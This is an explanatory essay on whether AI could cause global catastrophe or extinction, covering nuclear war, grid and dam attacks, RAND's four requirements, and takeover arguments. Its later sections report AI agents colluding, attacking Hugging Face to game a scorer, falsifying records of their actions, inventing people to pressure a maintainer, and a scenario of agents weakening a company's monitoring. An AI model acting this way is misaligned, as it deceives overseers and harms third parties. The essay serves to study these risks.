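Evidence from real fires partly supports each side. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might disturb the climate far away, but nearly all of it stayed in the lower atmosphere. In 2017, forest fires in western Canada put smoke into the stratosphere, and the Sun's heat lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres over about two months. This shows that soot can keep rising once it is high enough. It is much less certain whether modern cities would burn fiercely enough to send soot into the stratosphere.

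Congress requested *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The review follows four hypothetical cases, ranging from a single explosion to large exchanges, from the fires and smoke to the effects on climate, ecosystems and society. It finds major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, and recommends that government agencies support projects to compare models of the same war. It does not cover radioactive fallout. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to study the whole range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases.

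A large war could still be catastrophic even if the low estimate of soot is right. If an American and Russian war sent only 4 percent as much soot into the stratosphere, as Los Alamos found for the small war, the amount would be about 6 million tonnes instead of 150 million. By Xia's figures, that might starve around 300 million people on top of the 360 million killed directly, for a total somewhat below a tenth of humanity. But her estimates count only food lost to the colder climate. Farmers would also lose fertiliser and fuel, and cities would lose power and medicine, which could easily push the total past a tenth.

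### Why RAND expects survivors

The RAND researchers who studied potent greenhouse gases also asked whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war. They assumed that all 12,000 or so warheads explode, although many are in storage or waiting to be dismantled. Even then, they doubted that the war would cause extinction, and Michael Vermeer gives their reasons in Scientific American. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to kill everyone. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would make less soot than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

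The comparison with the asteroid holds, but the margin is uncertain. Published estimates of the soot from that impact range from several hundred million tonnes to more than ten billion, compared with 150 million in Xia's worst case. Her figures also imply that roughly a billion people would survive, and her team found that Australia and New Zealand might still be able to feed themselves.

Arithmetic also supports the point about farmland. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of it, including pasture, so each warhead would have to ruin about 4,000 square kilometres to destroy it all. Fallout also weakens quickly at first. Its radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour. Some long-lived contamination would remain in crops and soil for decades, but it would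 be far more likely to shorten lives than to kill everyone.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the war need not kill everyone at once, because once people had lost control, an AI would have billions of years to hunt down the survivors. This is a fair criticism of any argument that considers only the initial attack. But the AI would also have to survive the war, and a war on this scale would destroy many of the power stations, factories and communications it depends on. An AI that could manage without them would already have its own industry, and would have much less need to start a nuclear war.

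## Disabling power grids, dams and nuclear power stations

A large nuclear war would destroy power stations that both people and an AI depend on. Water pumps, hospitals and fuel depots all need electricity. The grid that supplies it relies on industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment such as turbines, valves and switchgear. An AI could reach those computers over a network, without needing to drill into a volcano or frighten a president into launching nuclear weapons.

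An AI would probably have to break into a utility's office network first and get from there to the computers that control equipment. It could then switch the equipment off or try to damage it. The number of deaths would depend mainly on how long the outage lasted. Most hospitals can get through a day on their own generators. After a month without deliveries, hospitals would have no diesel, waterworks no chlorine and shops no food.

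### Breaking into networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests advanced models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts.

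The same model did not complete Cooling Tower, which is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial ones. A newer version completed both ranges in May, as AISI reported in a post on the pace of progress, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

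AISI's two ranges are small and undefended. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

In December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Despite its name, it simulates the office network of a fictional research company, with no industrial equipment. It has stronger protections, and its builders did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, the newer one in a median of 15.4 hours and with $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

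| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network, 32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control, 7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
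| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy test was easier than AISI intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models more initial access than planned. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive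 Capabilities*.

Staying hidden may be harder for AI than breaking in, and an attacker who wanted to black out a whole country would probably have to stay unnoticed inside many utilities at once. In tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 percent of evasion exercises, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor. The score on vulnerability research rose from 85 to 100 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

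Tests on industrial equipment are rarer. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had advanced models attack a laboratory that imitated a factory, with real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The models reached their goals in all eight scenarios, and in one they got from the edge of the network to the control zone in about 16 minutes, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) ("Booz Allen warns of very fast AI attacks on industrial systems"). But a person had to approve every dangerous step, and in one test a setting that allowed only local control stopped the models from starting the motor.

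Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems such as those that monitor water treatment. Three produced workable plans about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also ranked at the frontier did so only 18 to 32 percent of the time, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. It also describes a real attack on a Mexican water utility in January, in which the attackers used Claude to find monitoring interfaces but failed to reach the operational controls.

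### From intrusion to blackout

The best-documented blackouts caused by hackers happened in Ukraine. In December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. A year later, an attack on one substation blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

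Software can also break machines. In 2007 American researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands remotely, and a few years later the Stuxnet program probably destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges. But damaging equipment does not always cause an outage. In December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at some 30 Polish wind and solar farms, which kept generating electricity.

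The Washington Free Beacon's opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* claims that Iranian hackers shut down a British power station for several days in the summer of 2026, and that no known attack of its kind has been more successful. The article also says that the station was fairly minor and the attack did little damage. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) said in March that nobody had yet achieved a large-scale breach of the US grid.

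*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that doing $100 billion of damage to the American economy through the grid would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. The hardest part seems to be coordinating people with different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

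An AI could be good at such attacks because copies of one model can work on many networks at once. At $168 a run, 300 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $50,000 in computing. But the copies would also have to get into each real network, avoid its security staff, learn to control different industrial equipment and then act together. No published test has combined these tasks.

GovAI also thinks that the strongest states may already be able to mount such an attack, and that fear of retaliation deters them except in wartime. An AI acting on its own behalf might have less to fear, unless it needed the data centres that the blackout would shut down.

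### How long the power stays off

On 28 April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, and their loss pushed the voltage up further until the system collapsed. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations and lines from France and Morocco. Because almost nothing had broken, they had the whole transmission network running again by about four the next morning.

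Texas had a longer outage in February 2021, when a winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment. The grid operator cut off customers to prevent a total collapse that might have taken weeks to repair. About ten million people lost power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from cold, but BuzzFeed News estimated about 700, based on how many more people died than usual.

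Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria is the best recent example of an outage lasting months. The hurricane wrecked the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected had died by the following February.

| Outage | People affected | Length | Deaths | Deaths per million |
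|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Nearly 60 million | Up to about 16 hours | About 8 in press reports | 0.1 |
| Texas, 2021 | About 10 million | Up to about four days | 246 to 700 | 25 to 70 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average in one survey | 2,975 | 900 |

The weather caused some of these deaths, so the last column overstates the effect of the power loss alone. Even so, at the Texas rate, the blackout of 100 million people that GovAI describes would kill several thousand, perhaps more because it would last longer. That would be terrible, but nowhere near a global catastrophe.

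Financial loss is a less reliable measure. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and Cambridge University described a hypothetical attack that left 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power (Insurance Journal). In this scenario, the outage lasts about four days and costs $243 billion, or $1 trillion in the worst version (Fortune, 2015). Even the lower figure is about $650 per person per day, compared with about $140 in GovAI's scenario. Lloyd's counted wider losses across the economy, so the two estimates do not measure the same thing.

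If the whole world lost power and people died at Puerto Rico's rate, about seven million would die. The threshold of a tenth of humanity is roughly a hundred times higher. But ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico food, fuel and generators from places with electricity. A worldwide outage would leave no such places, and the death rate could jump once fuel and food stopped moving.

### Why transformers could make it months

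A grid that shuts down undamaged can usually restart within days. British rules, for example, require the grid operator to be able to meet all demand again within five days of a total shutdown. Delay makes a restart harder, because engineers need substations and telephone networks to coordinate it, and the batteries in both run down.

To cause a blackout lasting months, an attacker would have to break equipment that utilities cannot quickly replace. The hardest to replace is the large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. Manufacturers build most of them to order for a particular site. One can weigh several hundred tonnes, and moving it may require a special railway wagon and weeks of planning. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a power transformer at about 128 weeks. Before the pandemic the United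 States bought roughly 750 large transformers a year and imported more than four fifths of them, so replacing several hundred at once could use up many months of normal supply.

That wait is for commercial orders, though, and in an emergency a government would send transformers where they were most needed. Utilities also keep spares and can share them. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation. The operator rerouted power around the site, avoided a major blackout and finished repairs in 27 days.

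Losing transformers also does not have to cause a total blackout. Ukraine has lost far more equipment to Russian missiles and drones than any hacker has destroyed, and it has kept supplying electricity by repairing what it can and rationing the remaining power a few hours at a time. Rationed power can still run waterworks and hospitals. To cut off even that supply, an AI would have to wreck transformers across a whole country before operators isolated them, and the protective devices that disconnect a failing transformer often work independently of the control room.

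### Would most Americans die within a year?

The common claim that nine out of ten Americans would die if the grid failed for a year traces back to a novel. People often attribute it to the commission that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electronics.

At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel by William Forstchen. In it, an electromagnetic pulse shuts down the country's infrastructure and 90 percent of the population dies within a year. Bartlett asked William Graham, chairman of the congressional EMP commission, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range". He added that the country had no experience of such a loss, and reasoned that about 30 million people could probably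 survive in a basically rural economy. Later witnesses and newspaper articles repeated the 90 percent figure without mentioning the novel or Graham's reasoning.

Graham was estimating how many people the land could support without modern infrastructure, and 30 million is close to the American population in 1860. But in 1930 the country had about 123 million people, and only about one farm in ten had mains electricity. Graham's estimate therefore looks low, even though farmers in 1930 had horses and skills that their descendants lack, and the cities had power.

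The figure also leaves out stored food. A person could survive on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so 340 million Americans would need roughly 72 million tonnes for a year. In early September, when maize stocks are near their lowest, the United States usually holds around 100 million tonnes of maize and wheat. Most of it is meant for animals, fuel or export, but people can eat it. Moving 72 million tonnes in a year would take about 20 long freight trains a day, and American freight trains run on diesel rather than electricity from the grid.

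Those trains would still need fuel, crews, working signals and someone to send them to the right cities. Refineries and most waterworks need electricity. Disease from dirty water could kill people long before they starved, and if public order broke down, the grain might never leave the silos. A year-long national blackout could therefore kill many millions of Americans. Nobody has shown that it would kill 300 million, and the estimate assumes that repair crews restore almost nothing for a year and that almost no help arrives from abroad.

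Even 300 million deaths would be under 4 percent of humanity. To pass the threshold for a global catastrophe, the outage would have to cause famine in other countries too, either by stopping American food exports or by spreading to those countries.

### Feeding people without industry

David Denkenberger, the engineer who studied ways to delay a super-eruption, has spent years researching what would happen if electricity failed everywhere. Without electricity, factories would stop making the fertiliser, pesticides and fuel that modern farming depends on.

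In 2024 he and a team led by Jessica Moersdorf estimated the effect on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the first year, while farmers still had rationed stocks of fertiliser and fuel, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 percent below today's. The worst-hit regions, which include parts of Europe and the Americas, might lose up to 75 percent. Most African countries would lose much less, because their farmers use less machinery and fertiliser.

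The world grows about 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals a year. If the harvest of all cereals fell by 35 to 48 percent, 1.5 to 1.9 billion tonnes would remain. Feeding 8.2 billion people on grain alone would take about 1.7 billion tonnes. The harvest might barely be enough, with help from potatoes, beans and other crops, but only if people ate nearly all the grain that now goes to animals and fuel.

In earlier papers, Denkenberger and several colleagues argued that people could close much of the gap by using wood ash as fertiliser, feeding less grain to livestock, fitting cargo ships with sails, and using radio networks to tell people what to do. Their calculations show that feeding everyone is physically possible, but not that governments without telephones would manage it or that a region with spare grain would share it with other regions.

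If industry stops worldwide for more than a year, a tenth of humanity could plausibly die. Japan, for instance, imports most of its grain, and large cities everywhere rely on daily deliveries. Extinction is much less plausible, because hundreds of millions of people already grow food with little or no machinery.

### Nuclear power stations

A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. An hour after shutdown, a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 30 megawatts, and a day after shutdown it produces about 15. Pumps have to carry that heat away, and if the grid fails they run on diesel generators.

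At Fukushima, the earthquake of March 2011 cut off outside power. Less than an hour later the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, and the Japanese government has attributed one death, from lung cancer, to radiation. The evacuation did far more harm than the radiation. Prefecture officials have linked more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among old and sick people who had to move.

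The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine had a much longer power outage with no such result. Europe's largest nuclear power station, which Russian forces occupy, lost all outside power on 23 September 2025 and got it back a month later. Diesel generators ran the cooling pumps throughout. The six reactors also needed less cooling because they had produced no electricity since 2022, and each probably gave off less than a megawatt of heat. A station that lost the grid while running would have much less time to restore cooling if its generators then failed.

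A long national blackout would put many stations in that position at once. American stations typically keep enough diesel for about a week, and since Fukushima they have added portable pumps and generators. When the diesel ran out, they would depend on deliveries, which a government would have strong reason to prioritise. An AI would find it harder to attack the reactors directly, because operators generally isolate safety systems from outside networks.

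One of the higher estimates for Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident so far, is 60,000 eventual cancer deaths across Europe. If all these defences failed everywhere, and each of the world's roughly 440 reactors caused that many deaths, the total would be about 26 million over several decades, around a thirtieth of the threshold. The fallout would also drive people off farmland when food was already short. But these would be regional disasters added to the blackout, which would probably still cause most of the deaths.

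### Dams

A dam failure can kill more people in a day than reactor accidents have. In August 1975 a typhoon dropped more than a metre of rain in a day on part of Henan province in China. The Banqiao dam and about 60 others failed. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to about 230,000, and the higher ones include people who died later of hunger and disease. Requests for permission to release water had not got through in time because the storm had brought down the communication lines.

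An AI could mismanage a reservoir that was already full, though it could not cause the rain that filled it. A control failure can also break a dam in dry weather. In 2005, faulty water-level sensors at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, led its operators to pump too much water into a hilltop reservoir. The water overflowed the wall, which collapsed, and the reservoir emptied within about half an hour. The flood swept away the home of a family of five, all of whom survived.

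The known cyberattacks on dams have done much less. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in western Norway and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. The river could carry many times that amount, and nobody was hurt.

It would take around 3,500 disasters on the scale of Banqiao to kill a tenth of humanity. The world has tens of thousands of large dams, but few hold back that much water above that many people. Rainy seasons differ from place to place, so only a minority could be close to overflowing in the same week. Staff can also usually work the gates by hand. As with reactors, the harm from even many dam failures would remain regional unless they also cut off food or power in the rest of the world.

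### What would make an outage worldwide

An attacker could hit many countries at once through software they share. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a malicious program becomes a global risk if the hardware it affects is spread across the world, and that several such programs might appear almost simultaneously. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that if essential institutions rely on the same AI models, one fault could affect all of them at once.

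In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, showing how fast shared software can fail. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover. Electricity supplies continued almost everywhere. Industrial controllers come from many manufacturers, often run old or specialised software, and rarely receive updates immediately.

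An AI would therefore probably need to launch several different attacks at the same time. If it struck one country first, operators elsewhere could disconnect their control systems from outside networks and send crews to the substations.

The separation between grids also limits how far a blackout can spread. A cascade like the one in Spain can spread only within a grid whose generators run in step with each other, and the world has many such grids, including three main ones in the United States. The Spanish collapse barely affected France because the lines across the Pyrenees disconnected automatically.

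Working equipment by hand is the oldest safeguard, and it ended Ukraine's first cyber blackout within hours. This requires enough people who know the equipment and can reach it. A utility that replaces those people with automated controls saves money every year, but it may not have the staff to restore power by hand after an attack.

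## What an AI would need besides a plan

A worldwide blackout would also cut power to the data centres that an AI runs on, so an AI that meant to kill everyone would have to survive its own attack. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon, lists this as one of four requirements for extinction. The study also examined potent greenhouse gases and nuclear war.

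### What RAND tested

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction if anyone survived.

The researchers examined three technologies. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They judged engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat but could not determine how likely it was. Potent greenhouse gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis, and The Sociable quotes the study as calling them "a true extinction threat", with or without AI.

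A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but the few hundred megatons of gas in RAND's scenario would probably leave the poles habitable. The hypothesis also includes the word "conclusively", so a merely plausible threat does not refute it. The study therefore shows that causing extinction with these technologies would be immensely difficult, but leaves open whether an AI could do it. An attacker might also combine several methods, and Vermeer and his colleagues accept that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

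In Scientific American, Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development because people value its benefits too much to give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain" catastrophe. His argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which his team did not try to estimate.

They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. An objective of causing it.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
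3. The ability to get people to help, by persuasion or deception, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any of these would fail. But the study's separate list for greenhouse gases is shorter and leaves out the ability to run without people. That makes sense, since the gas would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped.

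### An objective of extinction

An objective is the easiest of the four to supply, because a person can type it in. In 2023 someone told an early AI agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but made no progress toward that goal.

The more serious incidents of 2026 involved agents with ordinary objectives. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. Each was supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

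The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but mistakenly believed that the automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others.

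Wijk and colleagues had only a few days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The numbers may therefore be slightly off. The account of the motives of the agents under investigation is fairly strong, because OpenAI provided those agents' recorded reasoning.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no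 resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without breaking the rules. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. AISI cannot yet tell to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional.

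METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

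This shows that an AI can harm people who have nothing to do with its goal, though it is not evidence that any model wants people dead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expects extinction to come about in a similar way. In the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his view, a superintelligent AI would not hate people but could pursue its goals better without them. If the AI planned their deaths for that reason, it would still meet RAND's first requirement, intent. But if its industry overheated the planet and killed everyone, it would cause extinction without meeting that requirement. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent covers only the three technologies it studied.

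### Control of physical systems

The agents in both incidents gained access to computers and accounts they were not meant to use, but they did not operate any machinery. Tests of AI on industrial equipment are still few and small.

How much control an AI would need depends on the route. It would have to run a huge chemical industry for decades to heat the planet with potent greenhouse gases, but it might need to alter only what a few officers see on their screens to start a nuclear war.

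People may also hand an AI control of physical systems without it having to break in. Kokotajlo expects companies and governments to connect superintelligent AI to robots because whoever does so first would gain enormous economic and military advantages. Until the robots were good enough, the AI could coach unskilled workers through building tasks by phone. Control looks more attainable this way than if the AI had to hack every factory, but the handover would take years and happen in plain view.

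### Human help and concealment

AI is already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a short typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people, who were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. In three of them, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, usually for about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

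| Persuader | Extra agreement, in points, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

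The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

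But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable. An AI could talk to the same people every day, but nobody knows whether that would keep the effect going.

These results apply better to a rushed decision than to a conspiracy lasting decades. Someone who helped an AI kill everyone would give up far more than a pound, and would have time to ask other people for advice. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers.

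But an AI might not have to persuade its helpers of anything. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, suggests that it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people, who would not have to know what the work was for.

Helpers who knew about the plan could expose it. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, ten helpers would keep the secret for a year about 90 percent of the time. A hundred helpers would keep it for ten years about once in 23,000 attempts.

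The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence about whether AI can avoid detection. AISI's agents were active for about three days before unusual data transfers revealed them, and AISI shut everything down within an hour of discovering them. It admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. The agents in the Hugging Face attack learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes these as easily noticed tests, and says the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so people had either missed this or failed to stop it for about two months.

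### Running without people

Vermeer and his colleagues expect that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on would "almost certainly shut down". Most power stations would stop within days or weeks without fuel or staff. But solar panels could keep producing electricity for years, and chips also last for years. In 2024 Meta reported that faults in its chips or their memory had interrupted the training of a large model 220 times in 54 days, on a system with 16,384 chips. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, and half would still work after roughly seven years.

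An AI with its own solar panels, batteries and spare chips might outlast its makers for a while. But it could not make new chips once the spares ran out, and to reach scattered survivors it would need working machines and a way to repair them.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a much higher standard, under which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The population would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories as well as the data centres. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years.

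In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within ten years at more than 50 percent. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the robots mostly lack intelligence, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands, and that the robots break down too often.

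If factories now make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and output doubles every year, they will have made a million after about seven years and 100 million after about 13. That fits Cotra's forecast if a few million robots are enough. Durability matters as much as output. If robots lasted ten years, keeping a million at work would take 100,000 replacements a year. If each of those million broke down once a week, they would need 52 million repairs a year.

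Lee's caution comes from watching delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small ones working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere. This is good evidence about how fast businesses adopt robots, but weaker evidence about an AI that already controlled an economy, because such an AI wouldn't need customers, profits or permits.

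Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew how to handle the quirks of particular machines would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that companies have less reason to automate the many minor supplies that chip factories depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

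AI might need only some people before it could do without any. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough, following instructions through earpieces while millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and cables are spread across the world and each needs someone nearby. He accepts that, if people put up with it, an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before it could do without them.

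In that period, an AI that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, but much less reason to avoid a global catastrophe, which could leave more than seven billion people alive.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND should have analysed AI takeover rather than extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext.

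The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. But the German army had invaded four days earlier and was ready to occupy the country. Bombing without an invasion did not make Britain surrender, though it killed about 43,000 civilians over the following winter and spring, a share of the population roughly seven times as large. Rotterdam shows how few deaths may be needed at the end of a successful conquest, but it doesn't explain how an AI without an army would get that far.

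RAND's list of requirements would change a great deal if an AI already ruled openly. The AI would not have to hide, it would already command the physical systems, and people would keep it running while they built the robots to replace them. The objection is that this argument assumes the hardest step, which is gaining control. One reader of the Observatory's reply on LessWrong complains that it moves the goalposts, and another asks for a concrete example.

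The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of the same sum:

chance of extinction = (chance that an AI gains control × chance that it then causes extinction) + chance that an AI causes extinction without ever gaining control

RAND's study is mainly about the last term. The Observatory argues that the chance of extinction after a takeover could be high, which is reasonable if the AI had a motive to cause it. Neither estimates the chance that an AI gains control.

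Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI wouldn't need superintelligence to gain control. Systems about as capable as people could come to outnumber them and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they worked together. The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument, since hundreds of agents cooperated without anyone telling them to. But they were using OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could switch them off.

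Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks the attack was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, starting from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. She describes how agents might complete a takeover. They secretly set themselves up inside an AI company and weaken its monitoring. The company gives them more of its work, including developing newer models, which join them. By the time they control the company, governments and armies may depend on its systems. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be capable of the first step, a lasting secret presence inside the company.

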